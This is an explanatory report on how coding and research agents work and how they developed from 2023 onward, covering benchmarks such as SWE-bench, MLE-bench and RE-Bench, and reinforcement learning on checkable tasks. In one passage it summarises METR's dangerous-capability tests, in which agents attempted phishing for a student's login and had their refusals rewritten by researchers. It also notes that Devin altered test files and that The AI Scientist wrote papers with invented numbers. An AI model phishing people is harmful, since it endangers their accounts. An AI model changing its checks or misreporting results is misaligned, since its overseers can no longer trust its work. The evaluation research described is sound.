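# Coding and Research Agents: How They Differ from Other AI Systems and How Their Capabilities Have Grown Since 2023

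## What coding and research agents are, and how they differ from other AI systems

Coding and research agents are AI systems that work towards a goal in software or research by taking many steps on their own. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads the program's files, changes some of them, runs the program and tries again if the bug remains. A research agent starts from an open question and either collects and weighs sources or designs and runs experiments. Two widely used coding agents are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Both companies built them for software developers, but people in other jobs now use them too. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put Codex's weekly users at more than 5 million, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development.

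Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) acknowledges that the word "agent" has no agreed definition. Hannah Moran of Anthropic gave a short, workable one at a workshop in May 2025, describing agents as "models using tools in a loop" (Willison, 2025).

### Models, tools and scaffolds

A language model is a program that receives text and produces more text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words represented as numbers. A basic chatbot is a language model with a thin layer of software that passes it the user's message and returns its reply. The user then decides what to do with the reply. The model cannot open a file or load a web page by itself.

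A tool is a function that other software runs when the model outputs a request for it in an agreed format. Common tools include web search and the command line, a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. The software that runs the tools is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness. It also describes the available tools to the model and adds their results to the text the model receives next.

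Small choices in a scaffold can matter a good deal. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that the company's engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall instructions when preparing an agent for a standard coding test. The model kept getting file locations wrong after the agent had moved to another folder. The engineers changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the same model stopped making these mistakes.

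The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. It matters more to agents than to chatbots. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex resends the conversation history to the model at every step, including earlier tool requests and their results, so the text grows as the work goes on. An agent can make hundreds of tool requests before it reports back, which may fill the window. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process engineers call compaction.

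### The loop, step by step

Suppose that a shop's software contains an automated test, a small program that checks another program. The test expects a 10% discount on a £50 order to give £45, but the shop's code returns £50. A coding agent built like Codex would go through roughly these steps:

1. The developer asks the agent to fix the failing test. The scaffold adds this request to a longer text that holds general instructions, the list of tools, the folders that the agent may change and the rules for asking permission.
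2. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and appends the result: one failure, expected 45, received 50.
3. The model, called again on the longer text, requests the file that calculates discounts. The scaffold appends its contents, which show that the discount applies only to orders above £50.
4. The model requests an edit so that the discount starts at £50 exactly, then requests another test run. The discount test passes, but a test of the invoice page now fails.
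5. The model requests the invoice code, finds a second copy of the old rule and corrects it. All the tests pass on the next run.
6. The model outputs a message to the developer with no tool request in it. The scaffold treats this as the end of the turn and hands control back.

The main product of this work, as Bolin notes of software agents generally, is the changed code on the developer's machine, and the message at the end is a minor one.

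A research agent runs the same loop with different material. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the example of a person who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The model first outputs a plan and a search query, and the scaffold appends a list of results. The model requests one of the articles, which is behind a paywall, so it requests another. It records notes in a running document, revises the plan based on what it has read, downloads a government dataset and writes a short program to analyse it. Finally, it outputs a report.

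The coding agent's trace ended with outside evidence that its repair worked, since the tests that had failed now passed. The research agent's trace ended because the model produced a report instead of another request, and nothing in the loop established that the report was right.

### Autocomplete, chat assistants and computer-use agents

Code autocomplete is the oldest and simplest of the related systems. It proposes the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. It does not run the code or check whether the suggestion works.

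Chat assistants answer questions and produce drafts, and their users decide what to do with the results. The distinction between chat assistants and agents has blurred because chat products now come with tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT over a week in June 2026 and found that 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT. They warn that tool use is an imperfect measure, since an ordinary conversation can include a single web lookup. The products differ more clearly in what people ask for. Codex users mostly delegate work, while earlier research on ChatGPT found that nearly half of all messages sought information or advice.

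Some business software is also called an "agent" even though it follows steps that a programmer set in advance, such as sorting each customer message into a category and then drafting a reply. Anthropic calls such systems workflows and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs the process as it goes. The distinction matters most when nobody can predict the number of steps, as when fixing a bug whose cause is unknown.

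Computer-use agents are true agents by this standard, but they act through the screen, by clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on ordinary websites and programs. Companies often sell them as personal assistants. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives buying limited-release tickets and watching bids on eBay as examples of their tasks.

### What sets coding agents apart

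Coding agents act through text commands. This suits language models, which produce text, because programmers have spent decades building ways to control computers with text. Computer-use agents have to work through graphical interfaces designed for people. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, found that command-line agents edited files and ran terminal commands, while all five browser agents worked by clicking, typing and navigating.

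Their results can also be tested automatically. Anthropic stresses that an agent needs "ground truth" from its environment at each step, and software tests provide it easily because a program either passes or fails them. Automatic testing also lets developers train models on such tasks by trial and error, the method known as reinforcement learning. However, tests cover only what their writers thought to check, and Anthropic's engineers still regard human review as crucial for judging whether a change suits the larger system.

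Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo, unlike a ticket bought by mistake. Programmers use version control, which stores every earlier state of a project, and they can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where its actions cannot affect anything else. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the engineer Osmani lists saved checkpoints, sandboxes and separate working copies for parallel agents among the features of Claude Code and Codex.

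Limited evidence suggests that most agent actions can be reversed. Anthropic examined nearly a million tool requests from its business customers' systems and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Software engineering made up almost half of the sample, but Anthropic did not publish a separate figure for it and used its own model to classify the requests. Sandboxes also have gaps. Bolin points out that the one in Codex covers the built-in command line, but tools that users connect from elsewhere must supply their own protections.

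People who use coding agents can often judge the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, the person made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success, such as passing tests or saved changes, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level and above. Knowledge of the problem made more difference than a programming career. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%.

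### What research agents lack

Research agents that gather sources share some of these advantages. Their searches and page requests are text, and reading a page rarely does damage that needs undoing. But they lack an equivalent of the tests that coding agents can run. A program can confirm that a cited article exists and contains a quoted sentence, but it cannot determine whether the agent missed the best study on the subject or gave a weak one too much weight. Developers sometimes have a second language model grade the output. Anthropic, which sells models that could do this grading, calls the method "generally not a very robust method" in *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* (2025).

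People who ask for research are also often unable to judge the result. A developer who asks for a repair usually knows what the program should do, whereas people tend to request a literature review because they do not know the literature. An expert may notice an invented reference or a missing school of thought, but to a newcomer the report reads just as fluently with these errors as without them.

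Agents that run experiments fall between coding agents and agents that gather sources. In machine learning an experiment is a program, so the agent can use a command line, a sandbox and version control, and each run returns a number. Some of the more autonomous activity that Anthropic observed consisted of agents entering models in data science competitions, where a score decides the result. Most research has no such score. A number from a badly designed experiment is of little use, and no automated check determines whether the question was worth answering. In a physical laboratory, the agent also can't undo its mistakes. Anthropic's sample included requests to move containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals, although the company could not tell which of the actions were simulations.

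The two kinds of research agent overlap in practice. The agent in the economic example above began by reading articles and ended by analysing data. The two kinds of work still fail in different ways. Reviewing existing research fails when the agent misreads or omits what others have found, and original analysis fails when the agent produces a flawed finding of its own.

### Autonomy and scope

An agent's autonomy is how long and how far it works without a person directing or approving its steps. Its scope is the size and variety of the tasks that people give it. People often say that agents have become "more autonomous" when they mean that agents can do bigger jobs, which is an increase in scope.

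Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the role left to the user. They show how an agent with the same model, tools and request could handle the question about the American economy at five levels of autonomy.

| Level and user's role | What happens with the research request | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and reads; the agent suggests search terms and summarises on request | Microsoft Copilot |
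| 2. Collaborator | User and agent divide up a shared plan; the user can take over the agent's part at any point | OpenAI's Operator |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
| 4. Approver | The agent stops only for obstacles such as a login, or to confirm a consequential choice | Devin, SWE-agent |
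| 5. Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs or switch it off | The AI Scientist |

Coding agents appear here at levels 3 and 4. The research systems span a wider range. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which gathers sources, is at level 3, and The AI Scientist, which runs machine learning experiments, is at level 5.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five roles, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and compares them with the levels of driving automation. The same label can mean different things on different scales, which can mislead readers. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the five roles with another scheme in which the AI is the "consultant" and acts only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the human is the consultant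 and the agent leads.

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it ask before every action. This seems right, except that users make the decision as well as developers. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but Anthropic found that new users turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had changed how they supervised it rather than simply stopped.

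The second qualification is that an agent's measured level depends partly on its capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding user involvement in stages until the agent passes a chosen threshold. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. A better model would therefore raise an agent's level even if its designers changed nothing else.

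The AI Agent Index applies the same five levels to products on the market at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues sort their 30 agents into 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser-based agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Chat applications mostly ran at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, although Feng and colleagues had placed OpenAI's Operator, which worked through a browser, at level 2. The business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was setting up an agent, and often at levels 3 to 5 once it was running. A single product could range from level 1 in ordinary chat to levels 3 to 5 in a "deep research" mode, so the level describes a way of using a product more than the product itself.

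To qualify for the Index, an agent also had to meet separate tests of goal complexity and generality. It had to pursue a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions, making at least three tool requests on its own, and it had to adapt to new tasks. Together these criteria are close to what scope means here. An agent can have a lot of autonomy within a narrow scope. Some of the most autonomous activities in Anthropic's data were routine checks on whether computer systems were still running, a narrow job that needs no supervision. An agent that rebuilds a large program while a developer approves every step has broad scope but little autonomy.

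An agent's running time is often confused with the human working time used to measure a task's difficulty. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code ran for about 45 seconds before the agent stopped or someone stopped it, and around the start of January the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Over the same period, the research organisation METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models behind Claude Code, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. An agent may finish such a task in far less time.

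### Whether these agents form a class

There are serious reasons not to treat coding and research agents as a separate category. They use the same kinds of models as other agents. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their AI Agent Index relied on three general model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini, whether the product wrote software or filled in web forms. Increasingly, they also share the same scaffolds. In September 2025 Anthropic renamed the developer kit behind Claude Code the Claude Agent SDK, because its staff were already using the same scaffold for research, note-taking and video production. The Index puts Codex and Claude Code in its chat category with ChatGPT, and its criteria excluded tools that can only write code.

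People increasingly use coding agents for other work too. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, according to Anthropic. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that ordinary people began letting such agents manage their calendars and control their browsers at the start of 2026. If a coding agent can also do these tasks, it seems to differ from a personal assistant only in how it is marketed.

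Coding and research agents are defined by a working arrangement, which makes a difference even when the model is the same. When Claude works in a folder of code with a good set of tests, it gets test results within seconds that show whether a change worked. On an airline's website, the same model may get no sign of a mistake until the passenger notices it. Agents would be expected to improve faster in the first setting, and comparisons of the length of tasks they can finish in different domains test this. Software also remains the main use of agents. In Anthropic's study, about 56% of Claude Code sessions went to writing, fixing or testing code or to coordinating other agents.

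Agents also do much of the new office work by writing code. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that code can automate the use of other software, such as spreadsheets and financial models. Claude likewise produces Excel files and slide presentations by writing and running short programs. The coding agent's method is thus used well beyond software development, and this part of the objection is correct. The class has no clear boundary, and a product can fall inside it for one request and outside it for the next. Automated tests are harder to apply outside software development. A program that builds a sales forecast can run without an error while the forecast rests on a foolish assumption about prices, and only someone who knows the business is likely to notice.

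## The first coding and research agents, 2023 to 2024

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was one of the first language model agents that the public could try. The user typed in a role and up to five goals, and the program called GPT-4 repeatedly. The model split the goals into smaller tasks, requested web searches, wrote files and chose the next step without waiting for the user. Auto-GPT became the top trending project on GitHub, the main website where programmers share code. Its users soon found that it got stuck in loops, presented invented information as fact and cost money at every step.

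### Why the early loops failed

Small error rates compound over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it will complete a 20-step task about 36% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. A chatbot user can catch a wrong answer before acting on it, but Auto-GPT fed the model's output straight back to the model, so an invented fact at one step became a premise of the next. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will succeed more often than these figures suggest, but the agents of 2023 were poor at that.

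GPT-4's context window, which was small by later standards, made things worse. Once the early part of a job had dropped out of the window, the model had no record of what it had already tried there. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite window for such agents going "off the rails".

The models also had little training in working through long tasks with tools, where they would be rewarded only for finishing the task. GPT-4 had learned to predict text and then to give replies that people rated highly, which prepared it well for conversation. Auto-GPT tried to make up for the missing training with written instructions.

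METR (then called ARC Evals), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, recorded these failures in detail. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and gave each 12 tasks to see how close such agents were to acquiring money and computing power, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a computer's files to stealing a student's login with a fake email (the student had agreed to take part). When a model refused a task on ethical grounds, a human overseer rewrote the refusal because the researchers were testing ability rather than willingness.

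The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 attempts. All four found the password. Some also made a phone call through an online service, looked up an election result or listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the same name as its target, wrote an email based on that research and produced an unconvincing copy of Harvard's login page. It then tried to sign up for web hosting and got stuck repeatedly clicking the wrong part of the page. Many of its steps were competent, and its plan was plausible. Another agent, asked to make sure its own scaffold would restart after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if METR had not put a dummy in its place.

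Several failures look like chatbot habits. One agent described the steps of the phishing attack without carrying them out, and another gave advice on building an agent instead of building one. METR also found that the public version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more tasks than an earlier version, although it hadn't been tuned for this kind of work. This fits the view that agents were limited by how their models had been trained, but the evidence is weak because the earlier version also had a shorter context window.

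For one agent, more than half of the failed tasks ended in a repetitive loop. METR had set the models to always output the most probable next token so that the results would be reproducible, and Kinniment and colleagues noted that the loops might be sensitive to this setting. They also warned that their results were not an upper bound on what the same models could do with better scaffolds or further training. METR later replaced the 12 tasks with much larger sets, which it now uses to estimate time horizons.

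### How SWE-bench works

A person had to judge each of METR's 48 runs, which is too slow for comparing dozens of systems. Programmers already write automatic tests for their software, and *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used those tests to grade AI systems without a human judge.

They started with 12 popular open-source software projects written in Python. On GitHub, users of a project report bugs or request features in posts called issues, and programmers propose code changes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept those that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change and kept a problem only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which showed that the test detected the fix.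 This left 2,294 problems.

The system under test receives the text of the issue and the whole project as it stood before the fix. On average, a project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, and the programmers' own fix changed about 33 lines. The system has to produce a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch and runs tests that the system has not seen. A problem counts as solved only if every relevant test passes, both those that the original fix repaired and those that check that nothing else has broken (a median of 51 per problem). The score is the percentage of problems solved.

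In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. The models were not working as agents, since they could not run code or look around the project. A simple keyword search picked some files, and the model had one chance to write a patch. When the search was allowed 27,000 tokens, it found none of the files that needed changing in almost half of the problems. Even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8%, so finding them was only part of the difficulty. Claude 2 also did worse with 50,000 tokens of retrieved code than with 13,000, apparently because irrelevant code distracted it.

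Jimenez and colleagues also selected 300 problems that were more self-contained, mostly bug fixes, as SWE-bench Lite. It was cheaper to run, and many of the 2024 results below come from it.

### Devin and the dispute over its demonstration

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described an agent with a command line, a code editor and a web browser in a sandbox, able to carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Cognition also said, in publicity quoted in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, that Devin had passed engineering interviews at leading AI companies and completed paid jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

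The most solid claim about Devin was its score of 13.86% on SWE-bench, about seven times the previous 1.96%. According to Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), Devin attempted a random quarter of the problems, 570 in all, with 45 minutes for each, and solved 79. Cognition hid the later history of each project so that Devin could not copy the real fix, restored any test files Devin had altered, and published Devin's patches. Of the successful runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which suggests that running code and trying again helped.

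The comparison with Claude 2's 1.96% was less solid. Claude 2 had written one patch without running anything, whereas Devin could search, test and revise, and Cognition acknowledged that the two settings were not strictly comparable. The gap therefore reflected differences in the model, the tools and the time allowed.

The dispute was about a video Cognition had published of Devin doing an Upwork job that involved running existing computer vision models. The client had asked for detailed instructions on how to run them on a rented Amazon server. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the request and told it to work out the rest, so Devin never produced the instructions. The video also showed Devin fixing a bug, but the bug was in a file Devin had created. Carl Brown, a software developer who critiqued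 the video on YouTube, did the job himself in 36 minutes and said Devin had spent six hours on it and failed. Cognition had not replied to ITPro's request for comment when *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations* appeared in early 2025.

The critics accepted that Devin had gotten unfamiliar software to run and corrected its own errors. But they objected that this was not the job the client had advertised, and judging by the video, they were right.

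*Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), by a team at the AI company Answer.AI, gives a better idea of what Devin was like to use. The team gave it 20 tasks from their own work and counted 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin moved data from one office program to another with only a few minutes of human attention. When the team asked it to put several applications on a hosting service in a way the service did not allow, it spent more than a day trying and invented features that did not exist. One team member worked with Devin on a feature for hours, then gave up and wrote it alone in about 90 minutes. The team could not predict which tasks would succeed, so they had to check everything.

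Twenty tasks from one company is a small sample, and several of them involved Answer.AI's own unusual programming tools. Still, the results were unsurprising, because Devin had scored 13.86% on the test that Cognition chose to advertise, failing about six problems in seven.

### Interfaces designed for models

The Princeton group behind SWE-bench released its own agent in April 2024, three weeks after Cognition announced Devin, and described it in a paper that May. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold, so they could see what the scaffold contributed.

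"SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" (2024) argued that a language model is a new kind of computer user with its own weaknesses. A person can skim a long screen of output and ignore most of it, but a model has to process every token, and irrelevant text can make its next output worse. Commands that change a file also often print nothing, so the model gets no sign of whether the edit went in the right place.

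SWE-agent therefore offered a small set of special commands. The search command listed up to 50 matches; if there were more, it returned only a message to narrow the query. A file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. An editing command replaced a range of lines and then displayed the result, and a checker rejected any edit that broke the grammar of the programming language. The scaffold also kept only the last five results in full and cut each older one to a single line.

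With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench. On the Lite set it solved 18%, compared with 11% for the same model with an ordinary command line. Changing one feature at a time showed where the gain came from. The Lite score fell to 10.3% without the editing command, to 15% without the grammar checker, and to 12.7% when SWE-agent displayed whole files instead of 100 lines. A search tool modelled on those in human code editors, which presented matches one by one, led to a lower score (12%) than having no special search tool (15.7%). The model tended to step through every match until it had used up its budget or context window.

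The study also measured how errors accumulate. An attempt to edit a file had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failed edit the chance fell to 57.2%, and it kept falling with further failures. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21. Yang and colleagues concluded that larger budgets were unlikely to help much. This was reasonable for the models of early 2024, which tended to compound their mistakes when they took more steps.

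*From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) takes the idea further. It treats interfaces like SWE-agent's as a transitional measure and argues that developers should build software for machine use from the start.

### A fixed procedure instead of an agent

SWE-agent's results raised an awkward question. If the models were so easily led astray by their own earlier steps, perhaps they should not have been choosing the steps. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, removed the choice. Their system was a workflow in the sense used earlier, with a sequence that the programmers had set in advance:

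1. The model receives the issue and an outline of the project's files, and names the files most likely to need changes. A separate search by similarity of text adds others. The model then narrows these down to functions and finally to particular lines.
2. The model writes 40 candidate patches for those places.
3. The model writes tests meant to reproduce the reported bug. The system runs these and the project's existing tests on the candidates, discards the patches that do badly and submits the most common of the remaining ones.

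With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. No open-source agent did as well. Some commercial products solved more, up to 43%, but most had no published record of how they reached their answers.

| System | Model | Solved, of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, one patch | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | GPT-4 Turbo | 33 |
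| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 54 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 55 |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 96 |

SWE-agent scored only slightly higher with the newer model, so the model cannot explain Agentless's lead. Letting a model act through a command line had quadrupled the score, but Agentless, a procedure in which the model chose no actions, then beat the best of those agents by a wide margin.

Agentless still ran code and used the results, which is part of what makes agents useful. When Xia and colleagues chose among the patches by majority vote alone, the system solved 77 problems. Adding tests raised this to 96. At least one of the 40 patches was correct for 126 problems, so better selection alone could have raised the score to 42%. Agentless showed that in 2024 automatic checking helped more than letting the model plan.

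A fixed procedure cannot go back to an earlier step. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that if all the patches fail their tests, Agentless has no way to reconsider where the bug is. An agent can reconsider, if its model is good enough. The products that later became popular, such as Codex and Claude Code, let the model choose its actions. Agentless remained useful as a simple, cheap way to test or train the model itself. OpenAI used it to report the coding scores of GPT-4o and o1, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version of it to train a model at the end of 2025.

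### The making of SWE-bench Verified

By mid-2024 it was clear that some SWE-bench problems were unfair. Cognition had found one whose test required an error message with exact wording that wasn't in the issue. Xia and colleagues read all 300 problems in the Lite set and judged that 10% lacked information needed to solve them and 5% suggested a misleading solution. Another 4.3% were too easy because the issue text contained the exact fix.

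OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on a cleaner version of the benchmark. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) lists the faults they wanted to remove: overly specific tests, vague problem descriptions and software that was hard to set up. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 problems and threw out more than two thirds of them. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified.

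GPT-4o with Agentless solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% of the original SWE-bench. The score roughly doubled only because the test set had changed. Scores on the full set, Lite and Verified should therefore not be plotted as a single trend, although people often did this. Verified soon displaced the other two and was the standard coding test until early 2026, when OpenAI itself stopped relying on it.

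### The AI Scientist

Agents that ran experiments also appeared in 2024. They worked on machine learning, which needs no physical laboratory.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, and university researchers released The AI Scientist in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu et al., 2024) describes their attempt to automate the whole path from an idea to a finished paper. A person supplied a small working program in one of three areas of machine learning. The system then proposed ways to extend it, searched a database of papers to see whether each idea was new, changed the code, ran several rounds of experiments, drew the graphs and wrote the paper. Each paper cost less than $15.

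The first reviewer was also a language model. On 500 past submissions to a leading conference, its accept-or-reject decisions matched the real outcomes about as often as human reviewers' did. It gave most of the generated papers low marks, but a few scored high enough for a weak acceptance. The researchers read a selection and found serious faults. One paper named the wrong computer hardware and described a worse result as an improvement. The researchers compared the system to a beginner who can carry out an idea but does not fully understand why it works.

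*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025), an outside review, was harsher. The reviewers ran the system on their own subject and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. It also labelled well-known techniques as new. Its papers cited a median of five sources, most of them old, and some contained invented numbers or placeholder text instead of a section. Even so, the reviewers thought it remarkable that a machine could produce a complete paper at this price, with about three and a half hours of human work. In 2025, a later version got one paper through peer review at a conference workshop, where the standard for acceptance is lower than at the main conference.

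The system had automated the form of research, but the reviewers found it weak in the novelty of its ideas and the interpretation of its results, where automatic checks could not help.

### MLE-bench and RE-Bench

Tests with a numerical score were easier to trust. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI built *MLE-bench* from 75 past competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. An agent had 24 hours for each competition, and the team compared its result with the original human ranking. The best combination, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, did well enough for at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the competitions. With eight attempts at each, the figure roughly doubled.

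The scaffold affected results here too. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of competitions with AIDE, which was designed for this kind of contest, and in at most 4.4% with either of two more general scaffolds. The human rankings were also easier to beat in a few competitions that were years old, because the agents knew techniques that the original competitors did not have. OpenAI later used MLE-bench in its safety tests of new models before release.

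*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, 2024) compared agents with researchers who had the same problem, computer and amount of time, a comparison that Kaggle medals give little basis for. Its seven tasks resemble the daily work of an AI laboratory, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip or predicting the best settings for a large training run from small ones. Each task began with a working but poor solution, which scored 0, and a strong solution prepared in advance scored 1. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

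With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

The agents' early lead came largely from speed. They could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, and they already knew a wide range of standard techniques. On the chip task, one agent based on o1-preview found a faster solution than any of the human experts did. The experts spent much of their first two hours reading the code and setting up, and many had produced little by then.

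After that, the experts gained more from each extra hour. They could build on what they had learned, drop failing approaches and investigate surprising results. The agents often held on to a wrong assumption or repeated small variations of the same idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best when METR divided its time into separate half-hour attempts and kept the best result. Restarting kept errors from building up, but it also discarded what the agent had learned, and each new attempt was likely to resemble the last.

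For the 32-hour comparison, METR took the best of four eight-hour attempts by different experts and the best of many shorter attempts by an agent. Part of the human advantage at 32 hours may therefore come from four experts trying more varied things than four copies of one model would. The result does not measure how experts or agents would do on a single week-long project.

METR later added the RE-Bench tasks to the set it uses to estimate time horizons. Researchers have since moved towards problems without a known answer. For example, *Into the Unknown* (2026), which cites both MLE-bench and RE-Bench, is a benchmark of open scientific questions.

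## Models trained on checkable tasks, and the first research products, late 2024 to early 2025

The agents of early 2024 rarely recovered from their own mistakes, and better scaffolds only partly made up for that. The next advance came from training the models differently. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) says that o1 produces a long internal chain of thought before it replies. A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step, and models trained to produce it became known as reasoning models. OpenAI trained o1 by reinforcement learning but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explained how DeepSeek had trained it.

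### How reinforcement learning on checkable tasks works

Earlier training relied on text to imitate and on people's ratings of the model's replies. With a checkable task, software can score an answer that no person has written or read. DeepSeek's method has five steps:

1. The training software gives the model a task that has an automatic test, such as a bug in a program.
2. The model makes several separate attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
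3. The test scores each attempt, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
4. The software compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the above-average attempts more probable and the others less probable.
5. The adjusted model attempts new tasks, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the shop's discount bug, where the faulty rule appears in two places. Two attempts correct both copies and pass all the tests. Four correct only one copy, and two break something else. The scores are therefore two 1s and six 0s, with an average of 0.25. Guo and colleagues calculate an "advantage" for each attempt:

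advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. The four half-finished repairs get the same −0.58 as the two harmful ones because this test records only a pass or a failure.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
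|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success has the largest effect on the model. If all attempts at a task pass or all fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can already solve occasionally. DeepSeek's starting model had already been trained on a lot of code and mathematics, and Guo and colleagues think this helped it produce enough plausible attempts for further training to select from.

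Every step in an attempt gets the same advantage, including pointless ones. But useful steps appear more often in passing attempts, so they become more common over many tasks. DeepSeek's formula also limits how much a single update can gain from changing an attempt's probability. It subtracts a penalty if the model drifts too far from a reference copy, which DeepSeek renewed every 400 training steps.

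DeepSeek first used the method on R1-Zero, without giving it any human examples of reasoning. The model made about 5.3 million attempts at questions over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question. Its score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had taught it to. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added written examples and further training to make R1.

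### Gains on coding tests

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and gives each competitor a rating. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings for the company's models in simulated contests. DeepSeek tested R1 separately, so R1's rating is only roughly comparable to those.

| Model | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
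| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
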